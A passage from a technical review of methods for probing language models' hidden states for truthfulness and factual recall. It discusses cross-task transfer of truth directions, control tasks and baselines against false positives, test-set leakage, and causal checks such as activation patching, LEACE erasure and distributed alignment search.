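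Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the small loss in *The Confidence Manifold*. They recorded Qwen2-7B's hidden states at the last token of correct and incorrect answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions. They presented each answer in its original form and in four versions that added an opening phrase such as "To be precise," or "Simply put,". A probe trained on original answers had an AUROC of 0.998 on its training data and 0.926 on all five versions of answers to new questions, a loss of 7.2%.

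That comparison changes the questions as well as the wording. Without paraphrasing, the same model's AUROC on new questions was about 0.94. The opening phrases lowered it by only a point or two, which is within the variation between test folds. But this is about the mildest rewording a researcher could test, because the probe is applied at the end of the answer, where the last several words are the same in all five versions.

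Cho and colleagues also found 17 times as much variance between correct and incorrect answers as between versions. They measured this along PLS directions, which are chosen to separate correct from incorrect answers, so the large ratio does not show that wording has little effect on the activation as a whole.

A more informative test would use natural paraphrases and hold out both facts and templates. Haller and colleagues note that it is difficult to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning but differ enough from familiar text.

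### One truth direction or many

Researchers also disagree about whether models have a general truth direction. Much of their disagreement is about changes of task or logical form, which are larger than changes of wording.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had three models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers trained a probe on each dataset to predict whether an answer was correct. Probes for similar datasets worked on one another's data, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The most similar pair, trained on two sets of general-knowledge questions, was above 0.7.

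"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would indicate a substantial shared part. Two probes trained on different samples of the same dataset would have a cosine below 1, because a finite sample leaves many weights poorly determined, and that cosine would be the natural upper baseline. The cosines explained only 35% of the variation in how much performance each probe lost on another task, which fits Ying and colleagues' earlier finding that the ordinary cosine predicts transfer poorly.

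Azizian and colleagues offer two further arguments for separate directions. When they forced most of each probe's weights to zero, probes for different tasks relied on mostly different dimensions. But if several dimensions carry the same information, such a penalty tends to keep one of them somewhat arbitrarily, so two probes can share no dimensions and still read the same signal. They also found that adding the seven probes together worked about as well as training one probe on all the data. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. But directions that point the same way reinforce each other when added, so the result doesn't rule out overlap.

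The researchers' most direct evidence comes from tasks left out of training. A probe trained on the other six tasks did substantially worse than one trained on the target task. So did the best weighted combination of the six separate probes, even though they chose its weights using data from the target task. A more elaborate probe, which could send different inputs to different small networks, did no better.

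Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, are more optimistic. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions of the same statements. The number of topics on which transfer succeeded grew with the capability of the model:

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
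|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also transferred to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and did better with "and" than with "or" on three topics. The probes depended on the pretrained weights. When Bao and colleagues replaced these with random weights, the probes' AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

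The criterion for success is any AUROC above 0.5, so 0.55 and 0.99 both pass. This criterion also fails to distinguish a probe that finds nothing from one that scores false statements above true ones, which matters a great deal in a test of negation. The compound statements reuse facts from the training set, so they test whether the probe generalizes to new logical forms, not to new facts.

Bao and colleagues conclude that failures across negation come from the model, whereas earlier work had suggested that they come from the probe. Simple probes can transfer, as they do in the larger models, but their failure in the smaller ones does not rule out a shared direction. If a model has both of the directions that Bürger and his co-authors described, training a probe only on affirmative statements does not favor the general direction over the one that reverses under negation.

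Ying and colleagues propose a compromise in which models have a range of truth directions, some that work for many kinds of truth, some for a few, and some for only one. This fits nearly all the transfer results, partly because it could fit almost any pattern of success and failure. It becomes testable when it predicts which datasets a probe will transfer to. Their covariance-weighted cosine predicts this very accurately, but computing it requires a probe trained on the target dataset, so users can't use it to predict whether a probe will fail on wording or tasks without labels.

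### Where the results conflict

Several findings that appear to conflict measure different things. Haller and colleagues show that a probe trained on negated statements can still detect truth, while Bao and colleagues show that a probe trained on affirmative statements sometimes transfers to negated ones. Poulis and colleagues found complete reversals in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas Bao and colleagues read only one layer per model. These results are compatible if the model has both a general truth direction and one that reverses under negation, and the mixture a probe picks up depends on the layer and the topic.

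The results differ more for translation. Haller and colleagues found that translating statements into French or Spanish made truth harder to read in Llama-3.1-8B, even with a new probe. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, a new probe for the Chinese template was as accurate as most of the English ones. The two studies used different models and languages, but also different tasks. The causal questions contain the information needed to answer them, while the factual statements require the model to recall something it may have learned mainly in English. Translation may therefore interfere less with reading an answer from the text than with recalling a fact.

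Azizian and colleagues and Cho and colleagues disagree about whether training a probe on several datasets helps it on a new one. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets together, excluding the test dataset, raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five models with at least a billion parameters. The three GPT-2 models reached only 0.50 to 0.56, but they were also the only models without instruction tuning, so their small size may not be the reason.

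The choice of probe explains some of the initial failure. Azizian and colleagues trained their probes on all the hidden-state dimensions. In Qwen2-7B, a probe on all 3,584 dimensions scored 0.50 on science questions and 0.47 on commonsense questions, but a probe on five PLS directions scored 0.64 and 0.61.

Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on the kinds of data it was trained on, so its success does not settle the disagreement. A sum of unrelated directions could pass that test, as with the five templates that each had a separate direction. Azizian and colleagues' joint probe also came close to the separate probes when its training included every task.

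The range of tasks may explain part of the difference. Cho and colleagues used four sets of short factual or commonsense items, while Azizian and colleagues included arithmetic and word problems. Azizian and colleagues also found transfer between similar tasks.

The source of the answers may matter more. Cho and colleagues gave the model correct and incorrect answers written in advance, whereas Azizian and colleagues used answers the model had generated. When Cho and colleagues compared the two on multiple-choice commonsense questions, their detector had an AUROC of 0.957 on the supplied answers but 0.688 on Qwen2-7B's own. A supplied wrong answer may differ from what the model would have said, whereas a wrong answer it generated is by definition the one it favoured. Rerunning the seven tasks with supplied answers would show how much of the lack of transfer comes from this difference rather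 than the tasks themselves.

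## Checks that rule out a false positive

A probe can transfer perfectly to new templates even if the model never learned the facts. This happens most easily when each source has one arbitrary target, as with the 100 facts of Behnia and colleagues. The target label is then just another name for the source, so the probe can predict it from the source token alone.

### When the target only renames the source

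Suppose the activation at the source position is a fixed vector for each of 100 sources, and the vectors are all different but have the same length. A linear probe can identify every source by using that source's own vector as the weights for its class, because a vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other vector of the same length. If the researcher relabels each source's class with its target, the same probe identifies every target, even if the model has not connected any source with its target.

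If the researcher reassigns the 100 targets at random to create false facts, renaming the classes again gives a probe for the new pairs. For logistic regression, this probe is identical to one trained on the false facts, since reordering the weight vectors changes neither the loss nor the penalty on large weights. The probe for false facts makes the same mistakes on the same sentences as the probe for true facts, in both familiar and new templates.

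The model's own output layer cannot rename classes in this way, because training has already tied each set of weights to a particular token. In the idealised case, the accuracies are:

| Readout and labels | Model that recalls the facts | Model that never learned them |
|---|---|---|
| New probe, true targets | 100% | 100% |
| New probe, reassigned targets | 100% | 100% |
| Output layer, true targets | 100% | 1% |
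| Output layer, reassigned targets | 1% | 1% |

The 1% for reassigned targets arises because a random reassignment leaves, on average, one source in 100 with its original target.

One remedy is to choose an attribute that many sources share and test the probe on sources left out of its training. Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people suit this test because many share each birth city, and the cities were assigned at random, so a person's name gives no clue to the city. Real names can give such clues. For example, most elements whose names end in "-ium" are metals, so a probe for metals could do well on new elements by detecting the ending, apart from a few exceptions such as helium.

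Testing the probe on sources the model was never taught can expose clues of this kind. A researcher who trains a model from scratch can include some source tokens in the training text without a consistent target, and label them by the same rule as the others. If a probe trained on the taught sources predicts the labels of the untaught ones better than chance, the name itself contains information about the label. Invented names can serve the same purpose with a pretrained model, but the model itself may infer that a word ending in "-ium" is a metal.

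Even for one-to-one facts, the researcher can use the model's output layer as a remedy, applying it to the activation and comparing only the scores of the 100 target tokens. This readout needs no extra training, so it cannot memorise anything. Failure to recover the target is only weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent the fact, because at the source position the model is predicting the next word, which is usually not the target, and a middle layer may hold the target in a form that later layers still have to convert.

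A compromise is to fit a linear map from the activations to the targets' output vectors on 80 facts. The test is whether, for each of the other 20, the mapped activation lies closest to the correct target's vector. If the targets were reassigned, this would happen for about 5% of the facts. A large model requires many more facts because the map has thousands of inputs.

### Control tasks and selectivity

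When several sources share a label, a researcher can measure how much a probe is able to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read a word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag in every sentence. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

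selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it can memorise nearly all the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Dropout, a common way to regularise a probe, did not reliably help.

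Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it to guess the part of speech.

For a probe that predicts a city's continent, the control would assign each city a random continent and use the same one in every template. Accuracy on these labels in new templates measures how well the probe can do by recognising cities. If the test cities are also new, any probe will score at chance on the control, because each new city's label is random. Selectivity then adds nothing to comparing the probe's accuracy on the real labels with chance. For one-to-one facts, selectivity is zero whether or not the model represents them, as seen with the reassigned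 targets.

A result can therefore be true even when selectivity is low. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the study, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. If an activation identifies the word, a probe can use it to look up the word's random tag, so control accuracy depends on the activation as well as the probe.

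High selectivity can also be misleading. If most metals appear in template A and most non-metals in template B, a probe can classify elements by their template. Giving each element a random label breaks the link between label and template, so control accuracy drops and the probe looks selective even if it relies on the template.

A control must preserve the cue that the researcher suspects is behind the probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so one control gives all states at a position the same random label to show how well a probe can do from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes'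 AUROC exceeded that of the second control by 0.284 on average for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. To check for a template effect, a researcher can use both controls with templates in place of positions.

### Shuffled labels and description length

Descriptions of control tasks, including the one by Barez and colleagues, often say that the tasks assign random labels to "inputs". The result depends on whether an input is a sentence or a source. If a researcher shuffles labels sentence by sentence, magnesium may be labelled a metal in one template and a non-metal in the next, so memorising a label for each element doesn't help the probe. Accuracy on the control task then falls to chance, which makes almost any probe look selective. This shuffle is still useful for finding errors in the procedure, because accuracy well above chance means that test information has leaked into training.

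A single shuffle can be lucky or unlucky. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes for geographic knowledge, averages the results of ten. For probes that estimate a number, it replaces selectivity with the proportion of the control error that the real probe removes:

error reduction = 1 − (error on real labels / error on control labels)

An error of 4 on the real labels and 10 on the shuffled ones gives a score of 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Ten shuffles are enough for an average but not for a significance test at the usual 5% level. Even if the real result beats all ten, the p-value is 1/11, or about 9%.

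Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring how hard the labels are to learn instead of how accurate the probe is in the end. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a small first block of t₁ labels without any prediction, at a cost of log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything so far, and continue. The total is

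L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation)

where p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. A label that the probe gave a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and one that it gave 0.99 costs about 0.01 bits. A pattern that the probe finds early therefore produces a short code.

On ELMo, with a nonlinear probe, the results were:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
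|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |

Voita and Titov found that at the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so its selectivity is negative. The code is still longer for the random tags, because the probe had to learn them word by word. Code length also varied much less than accuracy when the probe's settings changed.

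Description length does not solve the relabelling problem, because true and reassigned one-to-one targets have equal code lengths, by the same symmetry as before. A simple artefact such as the "-ium" ending also gives a short code, so a short code shows only that the labels follow some easy pattern.

### What the tokens already give away

An untrained network has learned no facts, so its activations show what a probe can read from the tokens and the architecture alone. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced the weights above them with random ones:

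| Task | Embeddings only | Random layers | Trained layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Relation between two phrases | 55.8% | 69.1% | 75.2% |

In both tasks, about two thirds of the probe's gain over the embeddings remained when the layers above them were random instead of trained. A random layer can still mix in information from neighbouring words, which the probe can learn to use.

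An untrained transformer also passes each token's embedding up through its layers, so if the fact maps one-to-one to tokens, a probe would score as well on the untrained model as on the trained one, exposing the false positive. This comparison can't rule out every false positive, because training also makes spelling patterns and word frequency easier to read. A probe may therefore score higher on the trained model for reasons unrelated to the fact.

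Probing the embedding layer alone is a baseline that takes less work. At the source token, any accuracy at this layer comes from the name, so only the gain in later layers could reflect recall. If a name has several tokens, the baseline should use all of their embeddings. Otherwise the first attention layer will seem to add knowledge when it has only combined the parts of the name. At the last token of a fixed template, the embedding is the same for every fact, so a probe there should perform at chance, and higher accuracy would indicate a mistake in the data or the code.

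A text-only baseline predicts the label without using the model. In Kazei's study, a probe classified whether a question concerned events after the model's training cutoff with 98.2% accuracy, but simple text features reached up to 95.2%, mostly because the questions include years. For predicting whether the answer would be correct, the hidden state added 2.4 points to the strongest baseline over all questions and lost 2.5 points on obscure ones. Both differences are within the variation between test folds.

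In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) built a test set to make such text features fail. They probed four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for three properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. A prediction counts as correct only if all three are right. The baselines used word counts, short sequences of words and characters, or a separate sentence-embedding model.

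| Test set | Hidden-state probes | Text-only baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Main, 920 queries | 92.5–94.8% | 83.3–86.0% |
| Misleading wording, 220 queries | 58.2–62.3% | 35.9–38.6% |

One misleading query contains a quoted report called "Current Stock" and a question about a number in it. The title makes it seem necessary to look up live stock levels, but the answer is in the query.

On the main set, a classifier that uses only word counts achieves most of the probes' accuracy. The larger gap on the misleading set is better evidence that the probes use something besides wording, but this comparison somewhat favors the probes because the researchers wrote the queries to contain the cues that the word-count classifier relies on. The probes also lost more than 30 points on this set, so they too depend considerably on wording.

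Removing part of the input can reveal subtler clues that a probe may be using. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested probes on the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B for whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. The full probe had an AUROC of 0.962, but a probe given activations for the conclusion without its premises still reached 0.817. Many false conclusions contained an added negation and were implausible on their own. When true and false conclusions used the same words in different roles, the AUROC fell to 0.592 without the premises but only to 0.915 with them. The equivalent check for a fact probe is to run the template without the source, and the source without the template.

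### Another model's activations

A sentence-embedding model may do worse than a probe simply because it represents text less well. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) therefore used other language models as the baseline. It trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly. The probes used activations recorded at the end of the question, either from that model or from another one. If a probe only detects that a question is hard, it should do equally well with the other model's activations.

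On the full test sets, probes mostly predicted a model's success as well from another model's activations as from its own. Of the four models included, only Gemma-2-9B had a significant advantage from its own activations on factual questions, about 0.02 in AUROC, and none had one on mathematics. But two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe can predict one model's success from signs of the other's.

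Ashuach and colleagues next looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On three factual datasets, a model's own activations now had a significant advantage in 9 of 12 cases, with differences from about zero to 0.034. On mathematics, they still had no consistent advantage.

The way these questions were selected puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any sign of that model's own success points to the wrong answer. This may explain some of the gap. The result still supports the existence of model-specific signals, because such a sign is itself private information about one model's success, but these signals are small compared with what a probe can learn from the question.

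This baseline suits claims about what one model has learned. It is less useful for magnesium's atomic number. Most language models have learned that fact, so another model's activations should contain it too. For invented facts, a model trained on the same names with different facts would be a good comparison.

### What the model's output already shows

The probabilities a model assigns to the answers it doesn't give may contain the same information that a probe finds in its hidden layers. If they do, the probe's success doesn't support the conclusion, which researchers sometimes draw, that the hidden layers contain information missing from the output.

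In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, though the correct answer to half of them was "no". A probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. This difference ranked the conclusions fairly well, but the model's threshold was misplaced, 4.6 standard deviations from the average. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the score difference.

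When the models wrote out their own conclusions, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the hidden states did. Under the stricter marking scheme, the AUROC for the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.947 with these features and 0.818 with the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could see many of the errors in the text alone.

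Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report that choosing answers by hidden states is much more accurate than choosing them by token probability. They averaged the difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions, then chose among new answers the one whose activations lay farthest in that direction. On science questions, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy was 80%, compared with 48% for choosing the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 80.4% and 28.7%.

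That baseline is weak because the probability of an answer's tokens also depends on how common the wording is. It also used no labels, while the hidden-state method learned from 50 labelled questions. On TruthfulQA, a direction learned from that dataset's own questions beat the baseline by 38 to 45 points in three smaller models, but one learned from science questions beat it by only 5 to 13. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the output lacks the information. A researcher could test that by using the same 50 questions to fit a correction to the answer probabilities, much as Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold.

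Output confidence can also account for much of what a probe detects. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal for decision quality across 14 models. The rest may be real internal information, or something else the confidence measure misses, such as the difficulty of the text.

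For one-to-one facts, an output baseline instead tests whether the probe decodes the target the model would give. Agreement between probe and output is reassuring, and is a problem only if the researcher claims that the hidden states contain information the output does not.

### Leakage from the test set

None of these baselines helps if information about the test sentences reaches the probe during training. Every step that learns from the data, including rescaling, PCA and the choice of penalty, must use only the training sentences, whichever facts or templates the researcher holds out.

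Fitting a step on all the data before cross-validation inflates a probe's accuracy most when the step uses labels. For example, suppose the first PLS direction is fitted to 50 activations of unit-variance noise in 2,048 dimensions, with random labels of 1 and −1. An activation's score along that direction is its own label times its squared length, about 2,048, plus the combined effect of the other 49 activations, which has a standard deviation of about 317. Each score therefore lies about 6.5 standard deviations from zero, on the side of its own label. Cross-validating a probe on these scores would give nearly perfect accuracy even though the labels are random. Refitting the direction on only the training data in each fold brings the accuracy back to chance.

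For the same reason, the layer should be chosen using only the training data in each fold. Villuri and colleagues, whose data contained 30 logical structures, trained on 29 at a time and chose the layer by cross-validation within those 29. For the smallest model, this procedure selected layer 18 all 30 times, and the result differed by at most 0.001 from choosing the layer on all the data. The precaution made almost no difference there because the best layer was clear. It could matter much more when the dataset is small and performance varies little across layers.

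### Ten templates are a sample of ten

A grid of 100 facts and 10 templates has 1,000 sentences, but they are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. If a probe fails on one template, it may fail on all 100 sentences in it. The variance of the average accuracy is roughly

σ_F² / F + σ_T² / T + σ_R² / (F · T)

Here F and T are the numbers of facts and templates, σ_F and σ_T measure how much accuracy varies between facts and between templates, and σ_R measures the remaining variation.

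Suppose the average accuracy is 80% on 1,000 sentences built from 10 templates. Treating the sentences as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points. But if accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of 15 points, that variation alone gives a standard error of 15/√10 = 4.7 points and a 95% interval of about ±11 points. Adding 900 more facts would not reduce this error, because the effective sample size for a claim about new templates is the number of templates, 10.

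A simple sign test leads to the same conclusion. If transfer were no better than chance, each template would have an even chance of scoring above 50%. At least eight of ten would do so about 5.5% of the time, and at least nine about 1% of the time. These figures are a little optimistic when the researcher leaves out one template at a time, because any two of the ten probes share eight of their nine training templates.

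To calculate a confidence interval, the researcher can draw facts and templates separately with replacement, keep the sentences that combine a drawn fact with a drawn template, recompute the accuracy, and repeat the process a few thousand times. Villuri and colleagues resampled their 30 structures 2,000 times and obtained an interval of 0.950 to 0.976 for their AUROC of 0.964. Each structure also appeared in 20 subject areas, which they did not resample, so the interval applies to new structures but not new subjects. Choo and colleagues similarly resampled related queries together, in groups of eight.

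With only 10 templates, such intervals tend to be too narrow, so it helps to report the accuracy for each template alongside the average. The intervals also don't cover kinds of template that the researcher never wrote. For example, results from ten declarative sentences can't show how a probe will behave on questions.

### A checklist

1. Check whether each label belongs to only one source. If so, use the model's output layer or a map to the targets' own vectors, because a new probe can simply rename the sources.
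2. For shared labels, hold out both facts and templates.
3. Fit the rescaling, PCA and probe on the training part of each fold, and choose the layer and penalty there too.
4. Run the same test on the token embeddings, an untrained copy of the model and the text alone.
5. Train control probes with one random label per source, then with one per template.
6. If the claim is that the model knows more than it says, compare the probe with the model's answer probabilities.
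7. Report every template's score, and resample facts and templates for the interval.

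## Changing the activations to see whether the model uses them

A probe can pass every check so far and still read something the model ignores. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a tiny network as an example. It takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The output is therefore x. A probe can read x perfectly from h₁, but h₁ has a weight of zero, so changing h₁ never affects the output. Similarly, a name's embedding can stay in a transformer's activations long after the last layer that uses it. To find out whether the model uses a fact's representation, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the answer.

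### Moving a fact from one template to another

Suppose template A is "The atomic number of Mg is" and template B is "What is the atomic number of Al?" We replace aluminum's coordinates in B with magnesium's coordinates from A, then check whether the model answers 12, magnesium's atomic number, instead of 13.

1. Choose facts that the model answers correctly in both templates.
2. Estimate a fact subspace from other templates and, if possible, other facts, for instance by running PCA on each fact's average activation. Its k directions, at right angles and of length 1, form the rows of W.
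3. Run the model on magnesium in A and save the activation h_A at the element's name, after a chosen layer.
4. Run it on aluminium in B and replace the activation h_B at the name, after the same layer, with

   h_B + WᵀW(h_A − h_B)

5. Let the model finish its answer. Record whether it gives 12, 13 or another number, and whether it still answers in the form that B calls for, such as a sentence starting with "The".

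The formula changes only the k coordinates in the subspace. With P = WᵀW, and the fact, template and interaction parts from earlier sections, the change to the activation is

P(f_Mg − f_Al) + P(t_A − t_B) + P(i_Mg,A − i_Al,B)

plus noise. If the subspace is at right angles to the template parts, the middle term is zero and the patch carries over nothing of template A's own shift.

In the "shared" toy arrangement, aluminium in B is at (−1, −1) and magnesium in A is at (1, 1). Replacing aluminium's first number with magnesium's gives (1, −1), the position of magnesium in B. In the flipped arrangement, aluminium in B is at (1, −1), so its first number already equals that of magnesium in A. The patch therefore changes nothing, and the answer stays 13. A patch from magnesium in B would still work there, so researchers should run this same-template patch too. The difference between the two success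 rates measures how much changing the template reduces the patch's success.

Three other replacements serve as controls:

| Replaced part | Expected answer | Expected sentence form |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace with k directions | 13 | B |
| Template subspace, from PCA on template averages | 13 | May shift towards A |
| Whole activation | 12 | May shift towards A |

Patching random directions is a weak control because it barely changes the activation. Ten random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain on average 0.24% of the squared difference between two activations. A stricter control gives the random change the same length as the real one.

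Lei and Cooper's replacement at layer 20 was a related test within a single template.

### Erasing the information

Researchers can also remove the information, which is called erasure, and see whether performance drops. According to Barez and colleagues, erasure tests whether the information matters to the model's behaviour, while patching tests whether it is sufficient to produce that behaviour.

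*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erases information by iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a linear classifier, removes the directions it uses, and repeats both steps on what remains. When the classifier uses a single direction w of length 1, each round replaces the activation h with h − (w · h)w.

This can remove far more than the target. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used the method to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, an earlier language model. After 20 rounds, it had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. Their own method, LEACE, removed 17 dimensions.

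LEACE relies on a theorem that they prove: no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if, and only if, all classes have the same average activation. The method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change:

r(h) = h − Q⁺ΠQ(h − m)

Here Q rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, Π projects onto the directions that correlate with the labels, Q⁺ reverses the rescaling, and m is the overall mean. With two facts, this simplifies to

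r(h) = h − δ · [w · (h − m)] / (w · δ)

where δ is the difference between the two averages and w is the LDA direction. LEACE thus uses the LDA direction to measure how much to remove, and removes it along the difference of averages.

The choice of method can change which layer appears to matter most. In BERT, repeated projection had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. Linear probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers, so the layer where information is easiest to read may not be where it matters most. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) also reports that LEACE and a simpler projection along class means are more targeted than repeated projection.

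A drop in performance is evidence that the model uses the erased directions only if it is larger than the drop from erasing random directions. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several models. In Pythia-12B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, while random erasure raised it only to 0.63, so the model clearly depends on the erased directions. But 3.20 is also worse than 2.66, the loss from predicting with token frequencies alone and no context. Some of the damage probably comes from giving the later layers activations unlike any they normally receive, and not just from the missing information.

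If performance doesn't drop, the model may not use the information, but there are other explanations. The fact may remain in a nonlinear form, the model may read it from another token, or a later layer may recall it again. Erasure can also miss a fact whose direction depends on the template. In the flipped arrangement, magnesium and aluminium have the same average over both templates, so LEACE changes nothing, although a probe can identify the element perfectly within each template. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes a guarantee that holds over all the data from one that holds within each group. Fitting a separate eraser for each template would rule out template dependence as the explanation.

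Erasure works best for labels that many facts share. Equalizing the average activations for 100 separate facts can require removing as many as 99 directions, and the small models of Behnia and colleagues have only 32 dimensions.

### Isolating one attribute

A successful patch at "Al" may change more than the atomic number. If it makes the model treat aluminium as magnesium in every respect, the subspace represents the element's identity rather than its atomic number alone.

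*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this problem. It covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes and 150 templates. In one example, the researcher copies the supposed "continent" feature from the activations for a sentence about Tokyo into those for "Paris is in the continent of". The model's answer should become "Asia". After the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French".

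The *Cause* score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the new entity's value, and the *Iso* score is the share in which another attribute stays the same. The final score is their average. For Llama 2 7B, with replacements at the last token of the entity's name, the results included:

| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
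| PCA components chosen with a classifier | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a subspace of the activations where replacing the values with those from another input produces the desired answer. The multi-task version also trains the subspace so that this replacement leaves other attributes unchanged.

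Leaving the activations unchanged would score about 50%, because the benchmark uses prompts that the model answers correctly, so Cause would be near 0 and Iso near 1. The PCA result is therefore poor, and even the best result is a modest improvement. Every supervised method had difficulty separating some pairs, such as country and language, but language and continent could be separated.

The score on new templates suggests that a subspace learned in some templates works in others. But the new templates used the same entities as the training set, and an entity's activation is identical in all templates that begin with its name. Part of the transfer may therefore come from the architecture.

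### Can a patch create its own pathway?

Makelov and colleagues objected that a method like DAS can find a direction that changes the answer even though the model does not normally use it. In their tiny network, h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose a researcher patches from x = 5 into x = 1 along a direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would leave the output at 1. The combined patch changes the output because the difference in h₁ between the two inputs makes h₂ nonzero, which never happens in a normal run.

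They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small with unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". DAS looked for a direction that encodes which name came first, either inside the MLP of layer 8 or in the activation after that layer. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name (100% removes it) and, in brackets, how often the answer changed:

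| Replaced part | Inside the MLP | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% (0%) | 124% (55%) |
| Direction found by DAS | 47% (4%) | 141% (75%) |
| That direction without its ignored part | 14% (0.2%) | 128% (63%) |

The "ignored part" inside the MLP lies in directions that the MLP's output weights map to zero. After the layer, every direction can directly affect some later component, so the researchers instead removed the part that does not directly affect three attention heads known to be important for this task.

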